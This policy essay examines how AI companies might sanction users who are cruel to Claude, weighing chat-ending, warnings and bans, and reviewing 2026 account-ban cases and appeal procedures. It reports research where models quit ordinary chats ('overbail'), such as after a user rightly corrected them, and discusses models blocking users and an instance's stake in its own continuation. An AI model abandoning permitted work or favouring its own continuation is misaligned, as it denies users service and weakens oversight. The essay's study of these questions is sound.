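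Reviewing can also harm the reviewers. OpenAI warns in a job advertisement for a safety analyst in Dublin that the work may involve sexual, violent or otherwise disturbing material. A person reviewing cruelty to Claude would spend the day reading threats and degradation, sometimes from users in real distress. It would be odd to expose people to this in order to protect a model that may not suffer. Short shifts and psychological support would help, but the surest protection is to send reviewers fewer chats.

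### Human decisions for severe sanctions only

All three objections support the same compromise, in which software handles small sanctions and a person decides the severe ones. If staff checked every chat that Claude closes, the loss of privacy would far outweigh the benefit of catching mistakes. A ban is serious enough, and should be rare enough under this clause, for someone to read the record first. The law also limits some wholly automated decisions.

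The compromise fails if small automated sanctions build up into a severe one. For example, OpenAI's automatic count of violations could lead to account termination. Under a similar system for cruelty, the actor's case might reach a human reviewer with fourteen closed chats on record. If the reviewer only counts them, the ban is in effect automated. The reviewer has to read the conversations without assuming that the earlier closures were justified.

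A company that finds malware or a stolen account has good reason to suspend the account first and have a person review it within hours. Cruelty to Claude is hardly ever that urgent, so Anthropic could ask the user for an explanation and have a person decide before a ban takes effect.

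## Ending a chat, warning or banning: which sanction fits which certainty

A reviewer can read all of a user's chats and still be only 60% sure that the user was being cruel for no reason. Whether 60% is enough depends on the sanction. If Claude wrongly closes a chat, the user loses a few minutes, but a wrong ban may take away a tool they need for work.

### When Claude may end a conversation

Claude's ability to end a chat, introduced in 2025 and since extended to Claude Code, is a last resort. In its post on the feature, Anthropic says Claude should end a chat only when there is no hope of a productive conversation or when the user explicitly asks. Claude should not do so when a user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

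*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) lists the instructions that Opus 4 received with the chat-ending feature, citing a screenshot on X. These go further than Anthropic's post in one respect, because they forbid ending a chat during any mental health crisis. That would better protect the man who insulted Claude at three in the morning after his wife moved out, since he never said he might harm himself.

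The instructions also require Claude to give an explicit warning first. This is probably the most useful part of the procedure for the purpose test, because an actor rehearsing a villain's speeches can explain the rehearsal before losing anything.

Once Claude has ended a chat, the user can't send new messages in it, but they can start another immediately. They can also edit an earlier message and continue from there in a new branch, an option Anthropic kept so that people wouldn't lose long conversations. A novelist could use it to add, at the start of the torture scene, that the scene is for a book, but an abuser could also use it to resume the abuse. Anthropic asks users who find an ending surprising to send feedback, but its post doesn't describe any way to have the chat reopened.

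### What Anthropic observed before release

Anthropic supported the feature with a preliminary welfare assessment of Opus 4, which it carried out before releasing the model. It reported three observations:

- Claude strongly preferred not to engage with harmful tasks.
- It showed a pattern of apparent distress when real users sought harmful content.
- In simulated conversations, it tended to end harmful exchanges when it could.

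These behaviours arose mainly when users persisted with harmful requests or abuse after Claude had repeatedly refused and tried to redirect them.

The observations support a rule against cruelty only indirectly. Anthropic's examples are requests for sexual content involving minors and for information that would enable terrorism, and a model might avoid those without being averse to insults. Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse such requests, so it would probably avoid them whether or not it feels anything.

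Anthropic presents ending a conversation as one of several "low-cost interventions" made in case model welfare is possible, a description that would hardly fit a ban.

### How often models leave when they can

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the vast majority of users would never notice Claude's ability to end chats. Goa notes that the company has published no figures on how often Claude does this, so nobody outside can check the claim. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) does give the number of banned accounts. In 2025 a reporter for The Decoder tried to provoke Claude into ending a chat, but it kept chatting (*Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*). This fits the instruction to end chats only as a "last resort", though it was only one person's attempt.

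Ensign and colleagues provide the best public data on other models. One of the researchers, Kyle Fish, works on model welfare at Anthropic. The team gave models three ways to leave a conversation: a tool they could call, a phrase they could write, and a question inserted into the chat asking whether they wanted to continue.

The researchers then replayed real conversations from two collections, WildChat and ShareGPT, to three freely downloadable models. At each user message, the model saw the conversation so far and could reply or leave. The share of conversations that a model left at any point ranged from 0.28% to 32%, depending on the model, the method and the collection.

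These figures are probably too high. The earlier replies in each transcript came from a different model, which made the tested models more likely to leave, for reasons the researchers couldn't fully explain. They estimate that this may have inflated the rates up to fourfold. The inserted question also produced cases wrongly counted as a choice to leave, which the researchers put at 22%. After correcting for both problems, they estimate that models would leave between 0.06% and 7% of real conversations.

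Even the lowest estimate is high for a rule about extreme cases. At that rate, a model would leave 6,000 of 10 million conversations, six times the 1,000 cruelty violations in the earlier made-up example. Many of those exits would be for reasons other than cruelty, such as requests for malware. The tested models were also much weaker than today's Claude and didn't have its instruction to leave only as a last resort.

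A model can sincerely choose to leave a chat in which the user did nothing wrong, and the study counts that as a true exit, so the 22% is not the share of users whom the models misjudged. Ensign and colleagues call such cases "overbail". Qwen 2.5, one of the three models, left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake, because it no longer trusted itself to give accurate information. Messages in capital letters or a discussion of writer's block could also make a model leave. Disgusting subjects did too, and the researchers' example is a request to role-play finding a six-month-old tuna sandwich in a lunchbox.

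Several of these triggers overlap with behaviour that Anthropic exempts from the cruelty clause, since correcting Claude is pushback and typing in capitals is a common way to show frustration. Some models also left ordinary role-play chats, perhaps because they associated role-play with jailbreaking. Jailbreaks made two Qwen models refuse less often but tended to make them leave more often, so a red-teamer might well lose the chat just as the jailbreak starts to work.

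To compare more models, the researchers wrote BailBench, a test set of 1,630 prompts in 163 categories. The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for freely downloadable ones. But each BailBench conversation has only one user message, and the set leaves out abusive users, who usually reveal themselves over several messages. It therefore can't measure how well any model distinguishes cruelty from hostility with a purpose.

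### Similar features in other products

Microsoft's Bing Chat could also end conversations, though not for the model's sake. Ensign and colleagues report that it did so when a classifier was triggered, or when the model followed an instruction to stop responding in a "confrontation, stress, or tension with the user". Users complained that Bing ended chats too often. The researchers think this was likely because Microsoft used the feature mainly to avoid controversial output. An instruction like Bing's would make Claude end the chat with the programmer whose software release has just failed, because it ignores why the user is angry.

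Auren, a subscription app for personal growth that runs on Claude, gives the model more power by letting it block a user from all conversations, either permanently or for a period it chooses. Longer blocks follow repeated or very serious misconduct, and permanent ones tend to follow only abuse or serious violations of the app's terms. Graded timeouts are a good idea because someone who has lost their temper may need only an hour to calm down. Leaving permanent blocks to the model is riskier, since the model that felt provoked (if it feels anything) also decides whether the user may ever return.

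### What each sanction costs a misjudged user

Together with conversation-ending, the sanctions in Anthropic's policy form a rough ladder:

- An ended chat interrupts the user. This costs more in Claude Code, where a programmer halfway through a repair may have to explain the whole project again.
- A warning takes nothing away at first, but it may frighten someone into dropping a legitimate project, and the company may count it against them later.
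- Throttling or limiting access hardly matters to a novelist who sends ten messages a day. A business whose customers are waiting for Claude's answers would feel it within minutes.
- Suspension removes the whole account for a time. A tester accused of cruelty would also lose access to the half-finished tax return in another chat.
- Termination removes the account for good. The policy forbids a banned user to return through a new or existing account, and forbids anyone else to give them access. The user may also lose the old chats that could have shown their purpose.

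An older Anthropic policy also included adjusting the safety settings of a user's product. This isn't on the current list, although "limit" might cover it. For cruelty, a comparable measure would be for Claude to warn a particular user earlier and end their abusive chats sooner, without affecting anything else they do.

The same sanction can harm one user far more than another. Somebody who chats with Claude for fun can switch to a competitor the same evening. A company that has built Claude into its product can't switch as quickly, and ConductAtlas warns that the policy specifies no notice period, appeal process or refund for such companies. Anthropic has an appeal form, but a business could lose customers while it waits for an answer.

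### How sure a company should be

A simple rule from decision theory relates a sanction to the certainty it needs. Let p be the probability that the user committed a violation, L the harm of punishing an innocent user, and H the harm of leaving a violation unpunished.

Acting does harm if the user is innocent, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × L. Doing nothing does harm if the user is guilty, so its expected harm is p × H. The company should act when doing nothing has the higher expected harm, that is, when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × L. Rearranged, this gives:

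p > L ÷ (L + H)

To see what the rule implies, suppose that an unchecked case of cruelty does 1 unit of harm if Claude can be harmed at all. If there is only a 10% chance that it can, the expected harm falls to 0.1. The table applies both values to invented costs for each sanction:

| Sanction | Harm if the user is innocent (L) | Certainty needed if H = 1 | Certainty needed if H = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
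| Ending the chat | 0.1 | 9% | 50% |
| Warning | 0.3 | 23% | 75% |
| Throttling for a week | 2 | 67% | 95% |
| Suspension for a week | 5 | 83% | 98% |
| Termination | 20 | 95% | 99.5% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how to measure harm to a person and possible harm to a model on one scale. The reviewer who is 60% sure could justify ending the chat, but not terminating the account, in either column.

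The conclusion about bans doesn't depend on the exact figures. At 60% certainty, a ban does less expected harm than inaction only if H, the harm of letting the abuse continue, is more than two-thirds of L, the harm of taking away an innocent person's account. Many people also think it is worse to punish the innocent than to let the guilty go, even if the amount of harm is the same. They can include this in the rule by raising L, which makes a ban even harder to justify.

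Whether to end a chat is less clear-cut, because the answer depends heavily on how likely Claude is to be conscious. Goa reports that estimates within Anthropic for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ranged from 0.15% to 15%. If only a conscious model can be harmed, Claude should be at least 40% sure of a violation before it ends a chat under the higher estimate, and 98.5% sure under the lower one. The threshold for a ban is above 99% under both, so people who disagree about machine consciousness can still agree that a ban needs near certainty, though they may disagree about closing a chat in Claude Code, where L is higher.

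The rule also limits how far a company can rely on classifiers. In the earlier example, where violations were rare, about 9% of flags were correct. Even if it were certain that Claude can be harmed, such a flag alone would barely justify ending a chat, if at all. Claude's own judgement may be better, because it can warn the user and read the reply. But nobody can tell how far to trust Claude's confidence unless Anthropic checks how often Claude is right when it is, say, 60% sure.

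### When the user opens another chat

Ending a chat doesn't stop a determined abuser, who can immediately open another. The calculation so far uses a single amount for the harm of not acting on a violation, but a ban could prevent a long series of abusive chats.

Suppose an abuser would start 100 more chats, and Claude would end each one only after half the harm was done. Ending chats would then leave 50 units of harm that a ban could prevent. The certainty a reviewer needs before banning the user falls from 95% to 29% if Claude can certainly be harmed, and from 99.5% to 80% if there is a 10% chance that it can. A reviewer who was 60% sure should therefore ban the user in the first case but not the second, which is a serious objection to relying only on ending chats.

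The argument is weaker for bans because Anthropic could try an intermediate sanction, such as suspending the user for a day each time, as Auren does with its timeouts. Suppose these timeouts do an innocent user 2 units of harm in total and leave only 5 of the 50 units of harm to Claude. A ban would then prevent just those 5, while doing an innocent user 18 more units of harm than the timeouts. To prefer a ban, a reviewer would need to be more than 78% sure of the user's guilt if Claude can certainly be harmed, and more than 97% sure if the chance is 10%. Under these assumptions, a reviewer who is 60% sure should choose the timeouts.

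A ban may also prevent less than it seems to, because a banned user may have a second account that the company doesn't detect, as happened in the Tumbler Ridge case.

A long list of closed chats doesn't establish the user's purpose, since an actor rehearsing a part could have one too. The user's response to a direct question would reveal more. If somebody has ignored that question, waited out several timeouts and come back each time to make Claude beg, there is no longer much doubt about the purpose. A ban might then be reasonable, particularly to someone who thinks it fairly likely that Claude can suffer.

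### Whether ending a chat could harm the model

The calculation assumes that closing a chat spares the model something. Goldstein and Lederman (2025), in *Claude’s Right to Die*, argue that it might do the opposite. Their argument has four steps:

1. "Claude" can mean the model that Anthropic trained or an instance of it, which begins when a user starts a conversation.
2. If anything here has interests, it is more likely to be the instance. Two instances don't share information, can compete with each other and may behave very differently, as separate minds would.
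3. An instance continues to exist as long as its beliefs and desires are continuous, and this normally means only within one conversation.
4. An instance that permanently ends its conversation therefore more or less ends its life.

Editing an earlier message doesn't clearly help the instance survive. The new branch lacks everything that happened after that point, and Goldstein and Lederman doubt that many people would regard going back to their 2015 selves as survival. Their main complaint is that Claude hasn't given informed consent, because Anthropic offers the instance a way out of an unpleasant conversation without telling it what leaving may mean.

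If they are right, the rule must also include D, the harm that ending the chat does to the instance. This harm occurs whether or not the user is guilty, so the threshold rises to (L + D) ÷ (L + H). With L at 0.1, H at 1 and D at 0.5, Claude would have to be 55% sure instead of 9%. If D were greater than H, no amount of certainty would justify ending the chat for the model's sake.

Goldstein and Lederman recognise that the argument applies to more than the chats Claude ends. Users abandon conversations all the time, and on this view each of those instances also stops for good unless somebody returns to it. Since an abusive chat would end eventually anyway, Claude's decision deprives the instance only of the rest of the chat, which might have been more abuse. D therefore looks small in the cases the clause is meant for, but it could be larger when Claude misjudges a novelist who would have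 come back to the same chat for months.

The argument gives no reason to prefer bans. Terminating an account cuts the user off from all their conversations, including friendly ones, so it would end many more instances than closing one chat. Ensign and colleagues suggest that the model could instead decline to reply without closing the conversation, and answer again if the user calms down or changes the subject. This would avoid most of the problem. The playwright would keep her chat, and the instance could continue if it had anything to gain by continuing.

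### Refusing service for other reasons

Anthropic could reply that it doesn't need to prove harm to Claude before it turns a customer away. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a contract that includes the usage policy, and a business may have many reasons to refuse a customer. Anthropic's reviewers may have to read the abuse, screenshots of Claude begging may embarrass the company, and abusive chats use computing power that others could use.

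These burdens are real, and they would increase H even if Claude could not suffer. A café owner would throw out a man who screams at the coffee machine every morning largely to spare the other customers, whether or not machines can be conscious. But nobody else sees what a user writes to Claude in a private chat unless a classifier flags it or the user publishes it. Computing power is a poor reason for singling out cruelty, because insults use no more of it than polite questions of the same length.

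Most of these reasons also have nothing to do with the user's purpose. A reviewer may find a novelist's torture scene as upsetting as real abuse, and a screenshot of it would look just as bad. If Anthropic banned people on those grounds, it would have to ban users whom its exemptions protect. It could write a separate rule against, for example, publishing abuse of Claude to attract attention, and violations would be easier to prove because the posts are public. But the case for banning a user for needless cruelty depends on whether the cruelty was needless, and the company's freedom to choose its customers doesn't make that any more certain.

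## Bans without reasons

Users can't properly contest a sanction without knowing what it is for. Many people who lost their Claude or ChatGPT accounts in 2026 say the company told them little or nothing about why. No evidence links any of these bans to the cruelty clause. Anthropic's bans in April and October came before the clause took effect, and ChatGPT belongs to another company. These bans are still the best available guide to what a user accused of cruelty might be told.

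### Two organisations in April 2026

Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, lost more than 60 Claude accounts at once in April 2026. Its chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X and posted a screenshot of the notice. NDTV reports that Anthropic cited policy violations without specifying which terms Belo had broken. According to Business Today (2026), the suspension cut employees off from key workflows, integrations and past conversations. Molina objected that Belo could appeal only by filling in a Google Form.

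Belo got its access back after 15 hours. Tom's Hardware reports that the only apparent explanation was a false positive, and adds that nobody can tell whether Anthropic would have acted without the bad publicity. The vague notice and the restoration are well documented, but what triggered the ban is not. The OECD's incident database entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), also classes the case as a false positive, but its text is marked as AI-generated and infers the error from the restoration of access.

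A second case relies on one employee's account. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme, who worked at an agricultural technology company, wrote that about 70 colleagues woke up to suspension e-mails. Each e-mail invited its recipient to appeal personally, so alpinisme first assumed that the ban was individual and tried to remember what they had done. The employee learned only by talking to colleagues that the whole organisation had lost access. Its administrators had received no warning either.

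The company's separate account for the API, the interface through which software uses Claude directly, kept working. Anthropic sent a renewal bill for it, but the administrators couldn't check usage or billing because Anthropic had banned their e-mail addresses. The author wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites had caused the ban. A day and a half later, the company was still waiting for a reply.

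Organisation-wide bans would be especially unfair under the cruelty clause. If one employee tormented Claude for fun, 69 colleagues would lose their work because of a motive they knew nothing about.

Individual users also report getting no reply. In *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file*, the programmer hugodaniel writes that he received no response, not even an automatic one, to his appeal or his message to support. After a couple of days he received a credit note refunding his money. The title states his own theory of why he was banned, which he couldn't check because Anthropic didn't answer him.

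### Russian passports in October 2026

In late October, Claude users with Russian passports reported losing their accounts immediately after an identity check. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. He used Claude for work and personal projects. Anthropic charged him for his subscription two days before the ban, and he says the company gave him no explanation.

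A user in Georgia published a notice that attributed his ban to "a large number of signals associated with your account". It said staff had reviewed the signals and confirmed the system's findings, but did not identify the signals or the rule he was accused of breaking. Another user could export his chats but not send new messages, and his appeal failed.

These reports don't establish that Anthropic bans people for being Russian. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified the notice or a link to nationality. Anthropic's list of supported countries doesn't restrict users by citizenship, and the company hadn't commented on the complaints when Meduza published them. People who pass a check also have little reason to post about it. China, like Russia, isn't a supported country, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location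 and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) says that some Chinese passport holders kept their access while others reported closures.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists four possible reasons for a ban after verification: repeated violations of the usage policy, creating the account from an unsupported location, breaking the terms of service, and being under 18. The man in New Zealand could try to rebut each of them, but he can't know which one led to his ban.

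Users inside Russia had received similarly vague letters a few weeks earlier. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) describes bans from 1 October that Anthropic attributed to suspicious signals. One user had paid $200 a month for over a year and connected through a server in Helsinki. Russia is not a supported country, so many of these bans were probably correct under Anthropic's rules. One sentence about location would have explained them and distinguished them from the New Zealand case.

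### The ChatGPT deactivations of November 2026

On 7 November, ChatGPT users began reporting that OpenAI had deactivated their accounts, including some with $200-a-month subscriptions. *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), describes one subscriber who belonged to OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity work and logged in with a physical security key. He saw only the error code "account_deactivated" and received no e-mail. He suspected that connecting through VPN servers in different regions had caused the ban.

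OpenAI did give another subscriber a reason, saying that his account appeared to be linked to one it had closed earlier. He denied having any other account and appealed, but OpenAI rejected the appeal about an hour later. Other users reported losing notes and diaries they had kept in ChatGPT.

The claim that OpenAI refused appeals within minutes has weaker support. VPNLab's *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200 Pro subscribers* (2026) quotes a post on OpenAI's forum by a user who had paid for about four years. He wrote that OpenAI rejected his first appeal within minutes and his second, more detailed one in about a minute, "too fast for anyone to have read it". If the times are right, he was probably correct that nobody read it, but they don't show whether the ban was wrong.

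OpenAI's support account told the first subscriber that it couldn't discuss individual accounts on a public forum and directed him to the appeal form. This protects users' privacy, but doesn't explain why he received no e-mail. The Chinese business newspaper National Business Daily (每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026)) reported that, as of 8 November, OpenAI had made no announcement about the bans and had not disclosed their number.

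Users and journalists proposed their own explanations for the bans. The technology outlet Machine Heart (机器之心) reports in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) that the bans seemed concentrated on resold API credit, shared accounts and services that repackage ChatGPT. It also mentions new limits on how many paid accounts can share a device or card, and a usage policy due on 20 November, but calls all the explanations speculation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) also describes the reports as unverified. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether these bans were one campaign or several unrelated decisions that people noticed at the same time.

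Earlier bans show that OpenAI sometimes corrects mistakes. Machine Heart describes a security researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" after he did reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works). Eleven days later the company apologised, restored the account and wrote that it had never prohibited reverse engineering. VPNLab mentions another user who was banned in June and got the account back about a week later with an apology, but on the free plan instead of the paid one.

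In the forum thread *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a customer suspected that commands for moving a server had looked like an attack. OpenAI's message mentioned a safety violation but gave no appeal link, and after ten days the customer's organisation was still locked out.

### Promises to warn users

Anthropic's statements about warnings are hard to reconcile. One help page promises a warning before suspension, but the promise appears in a passage about illegal content and unfounded reports, so it may not apply to other bans. Another says Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts break the policy. In August 2025, Anthropic wrote more cautiously that it "may take enforcement actions such as warning, suspending, or terminating" access. The current usage policy also makes warnings optional and lets the company act on suspicion alone.

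Warnings are more important under the lower standard. A company that only suspects a violation may have little more than a classifier's score, rather than a finding it can share with the user. A warning would be an easy way to find out whether the score is right.

OpenAI also says that it warns users before deactivating their accounts. The November reports of bans without a warning don't prove that it broke this procedure, because it may treat resale or evasion differently from a prohibited prompt. It would have good reason to, since warning someone who runs a thousand stolen accounts mostly gives them time to move their business elsewhere.

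A warning suits cruelty to Claude because such cruelty is rarely urgent and the user can stop or explain it. Claude's own warning before it closes a chat isn't enough if the company is considering a ban. A user who expects to lose only one conversation may ignore that warning, but would probably answer more carefully if they knew their whole account was at risk.

### Why silence matters more when purpose is in doubt

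Many accusations concern facts that a user can disprove with a document. Accusations about purpose are different, because the user first has to know which conversation needs explaining. The following notices are invented, except that the first three resemble reasons in the companies' rules or in users' reports:

| What the company tells the user | What an honest user can do |
|---|---|
| You are in an unsupported region | Send a visa, a lease or a phone bill |
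| You are under 18 | Send an identity document |
| Your account is linked to a banned one | Deny it, but hardly disprove it without knowing which account |
| You abused Claude in three named chats | Explain the play or the experiment |
| You broke the usage policy | Guess |

The playwright who spent three evenings telling Claude it was worthless may also have asked it about poisons for a different play and acted out a scene in which she posed as a police officer. If Anthropic tells her only that she broke its policy, she might write a careful explanation of the poisons. The reviewer, who is looking at the three evenings, would find her appeal irrelevant and perhaps evasive. She might also draw attention to a chat nobody had questioned.

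A ban can also remove her evidence, unless she can still open or export her old chats. One of the Claude users in Meduza's article could export his data, but several ChatGPT users say they lost theirs.

Even a wrong reason for a ban is more useful than none, because the user can try to correct it. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a history of Claude bans, describes a user in mainland China who had worried for over a year that Anthropic would discover his location. The company banned him because its system classified him as under 18. He could have corrected that with an identity document, but the document might also have revealed his location, which was a valid reason to ban him.

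Unexplained bans may also deter people from permitted uses. Suppose Claude saves a novelist $30 worth of time on a torture scene, and losing her account would cost her $3,000. She should write the scene without Claude if she thinks the risk of a ban is above 1%. The real risk might be one in 100,000, but she can't learn that from stories of unexplained bans. The agricultural company's employee similarly complained that banning without warning "makes every move dangerous". It is unknown how many people avoid permitted subjects for this reason.

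### The companies' case for saying little

Explanations can help people who evade the rules. Yuan reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic suspected distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Someone with that many accounts can use each ban to learn what gets an account banned.

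For example, if Anthropic banned any account that sent more than a certain number of requests an hour, somewhere between 1 and 1,000, an evader could find the limit with ten accounts. They could set the first to 500 requests an hour, try 250 next if it was banned or 750 if it was not, and keep halving the range. If Anthropic used many signals at once, the evader would not know which had caused a ban, so a notice that named the signal would save them a lot of work.

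But in this example, the evader still learns from the ban itself by comparing accounts, even if the company explains nothing. An ordinary user has only one account and can't make that comparison. Withholding the rule therefore slows the evader down, but it leaves an honest user with no information about why they were banned.

Companies can also argue that most of the accounts they ban have no honest user behind them. This is plausible, since the reports about ChatGPT point mainly to bulk registration, resale and shared payment cards, and Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in half a year could hardly all have fallen on individual customers with a grievance. Careful letters to automated accounts would be wasted. Still, if 99% of those bans hit fraudulent accounts, the other 1% would be 114,000 accounts. Some ordinary users may also lose their accounts by association. *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026),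 from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经), reports that several ChatGPT users described ordinary use but were told their accounts were linked to banned ones.

A company that bans an account for a particular violation presumably has a record of it, and software can name the rule in an e-mail for almost nothing. Cost is a fair objection to writing individual letters about millions of bans, but cruelty bans should be few enough for somebody to write a few sentences about each by hand.

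Companies also have reason to be cautious because some notices would be dangerous. A user planning violence shouldn't learn from an e-mail that the police have seen a particular chat. That danger justifies an exception for such cases, but it doesn't apply to insults to a model.

### What rule-breaking customers are worth

Bans also affect a company's income. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator ahead of its stock market listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the filing attributes an estimated 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of the year to customers who broke the company's rules. The estimate covers what they paid before Anthropic limited or ended their access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7%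 of Revenue* (2026) reports revenue of $33.242 billion for the period, so these customers brought in about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

This gives Anthropic a reason not to ban people carelessly, since it loses money whenever it mistakenly bans a paying customer. A company that earns so much from violators might even be tempted to ignore violations. According to the filing, stricter enforcement could reduce revenue growth.

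Anthropic also has incentives to close accounts. Some violators are competitors copying Claude, and others may use far more computing power than they pay for. Anthropic told investors that it expanded enforcement in August and September, so it also has a reason to show results, and a total of closed accounts doesn't show which closures were mistakes. The revenue estimate similarly depends on which customers Anthropic identified as violators, so it would include payments from any honest customers it wrongly identified and miss payments from violators it never found.

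Anthropic's incentive to be careful also depends on what the user pays. A $200 monthly plan brings in $2,400 a year, so if we count revenue rather than profit, a five-minute review costing $2.50 is worthwhile when the chance that the ban is wrong is more than about 0.1%. For a free user, the review is unprofitable however likely the ban is to be wrong, so a hobbyist testing Claude on a free account can't rely on Anthropic's commercial interest to get an explanation.

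The figure supports the argument for secrecy in one respect, since EconoTimes reports that Anthropic warned some violators could get around safeguards or return through replacement accounts. The figure doesn't show that cruelty is common or profitable, because the filing covers violations of the usage policy and the commercial terms together.

### Whether explanations change behaviour

The best evidence on explanations comes from Reddit, a discussion site whose moderators sometimes explain why they removed a post. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million posts. Users who received an explanation had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which weakens the argument that useful explanations must be expensive.

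The study was observational, so the effect of explanations can't be fully separated from how moderators chose who received them. Moderators may have explained more often in communities with clearer rules, or to people who seemed likely to listen. The study also concerned removed posts. Users can post again after a removal, but a permanent ban leaves them no chance to behave better on that account. The results therefore provide more direct support for explaining warnings and temporary suspensions than for explaining permanent bans, where the main reason to explain is to uncover mistakes.

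Explanations may influence other people too. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2024), Jhaver, Rathi and Saha examined 85.5 million posts from two large Reddit communities. Users who saw explanations of why other people's posts had been removed later posted more than similar users who hadn't. This is some evidence against the fear that explaining sanctions scares people away. Conversations with Claude are private, so other users could learn from bans only if Anthropic published anonymised examples.

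Neither study tested professional evaders with thousands of accounts. The companies may well be right that such people would use explanations to avoid detection, but that is a reason to treat them differently from a novelist, who should still be told the reason for a ban.

### Naming the rule and the conversation

A company can explain a ban without revealing how it found the violation. Anthropic could tell the playwright that on three dates in November she told Claude it would be deleted and ordered it to beg, that this appeared to break the rule against needless cruelty, and that she has two weeks to explain. She already knows what she typed, and the notice wouldn't mention a classifier, a threshold or the number of flags.

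An abuser who received the same notice could falsely claim to be writing a play, as they could whenever a company asks about purpose. The abuser would also learn which messages led to the ban, though that would be fairly obvious after three evenings of abuse.

This approach works less well when the accusation doesn't concern a conversation. The ChatGPT subscriber with the alleged second account knew what OpenAI suspected but couldn't rebut it. OpenAI could have told him roughly when it closed the other account, and why, without disclosing whether a device, card or address linked the two. He might then have recognised the account as a relative's or a former colleague's. For large-scale fraud, a company could reasonably name only the rule it believes was broken.

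Organisations need a different notice. It should tell the administrator which rule is at issue and whether the ban covers one employee or everybody. The administrator should also keep access to billing. But the conversation may be private, particularly if the employee was hostile because of a personal crisis, so Anthropic should send its details only to the employee. It should leave the other 69 accounts open while it waits for an answer.

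## How appeals work and what their figures show

Anthropic reversed about one in ten of the bans that users appealed in the first half of 2026. That share depends as much on who appeals and how the company handles appeals as on how often its bans are wrong.

### Appealing to Anthropic

According to Anthropic's help page, a banned user logs in at claude.ai with the banned account, fills in an appeal form and waits for the Safeguards team to investigate. Anthropic says the same team designs the systems that detect violations. Different people may design the systems and review the appeals, but the company doesn't promise that.

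Users must log in to open the appeal form. An older copy of Anthropic's *Trust and Safety Warnings and Appeals* page required account information instead, so the login requirement seems to be newer. The requirement makes it harder to file appeals in bulk, but anyone who can't reach the form has no obvious way to appeal. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) reports that some users saw only a message that their account would remain closed, with no appeal form.

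Anthropic sets no deadline for answering appeals. It warns on its page that replies are taking longer than normal because of a "recent launch", but an older copy of the page has the same sentence. Either appeals have been slow for a long time or nobody has updated the notice. One user wrote in the post *None-US Claude users* that Anthropic estimated about ten business days.

Every banned user can request an export of their data or delete their account from the screen with the appeal form. Anthropic may restrict what the export contains, depending on the violation. The same user's export contained almost nothing.

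Anthropic has a separate route for members of an organisation that it has paused because of unusual activity. Members whose own accounts are in good standing see a list of the paused organisations when they log in, and can click "Request a review" next to each one.

Users contest warnings by e-mail, giving their account details and describing the situation. For businesses that use Claude through the API, warnings depend on the level of violations across the whole account, so a business may receive a warning because of what several of its customers wrote. It would need to know which conversations Anthropic meant before it could answer.

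### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI asks banned users to appeal through the link in the e-mail announcing the ban. Those who can't open it can use a web form, and those who never received the e-mail can ask for help in a support chat. OpenAI accepts appeals against warnings in the same way.

OpenAI's list of what to include in an appeal mostly suits people whose accounts were hacked. OpenAI asks for the dates of the suspected break-in and details of any card charges the user doesn't recognise. Someone accused of misusing ChatGPT has to rely on one item, "any relevant context or details regarding your usage". OpenAI promises to respond as promptly as possible, though its document *UK Online Safety Act* says complex cases may take longer.

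OpenAI users have no clearly documented next step after a failed appeal. In the forum thread *Request for Human Review*, a user who had lost an appeal asked for a person to read the account's logs and was told that the forum couldn't help with bans.

Google's procedure is more explicit. According to Google's *Your account is disabled*, users get an explanation when they try to sign in, and can then select "Start Appeal". For some violations, Google considers up to two appeals. Users can include more information in the second, which a Google reviewer re-evaluates. Google closes any further appeals. Users can often download their data, but not after certain violations, such as child sexual exploitation.

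This procedure is for people who have lost their whole Google account, including e-mail. Developers who lose access to Gemini alone may have to appeal through Google Cloud. One developer wrote in *Gemini Access Blocked for “Policy Violation”* that Google had promised an answer within two business days but hadn't replied after 14 days.

The closest documented procedure for xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is that of the social network X. Users with suspended X accounts can confirm a phone number or e-mail address, which may restore their access, or file an appeal. This procedure may not apply to a separate xAI account.

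The three better-documented procedures compare as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the ban | Not promised | "May" give details and reasons | Explanation at sign-in |
| Deadline for an answer | None | None | None |
| Reviewer who did not make the first decision | Not promised | Not promised | Not promised |
| Chance to submit evidence | Appeal form | Context and account details | More information in a second appeal |
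| Second appeal | Not described | Not described | For some violations |

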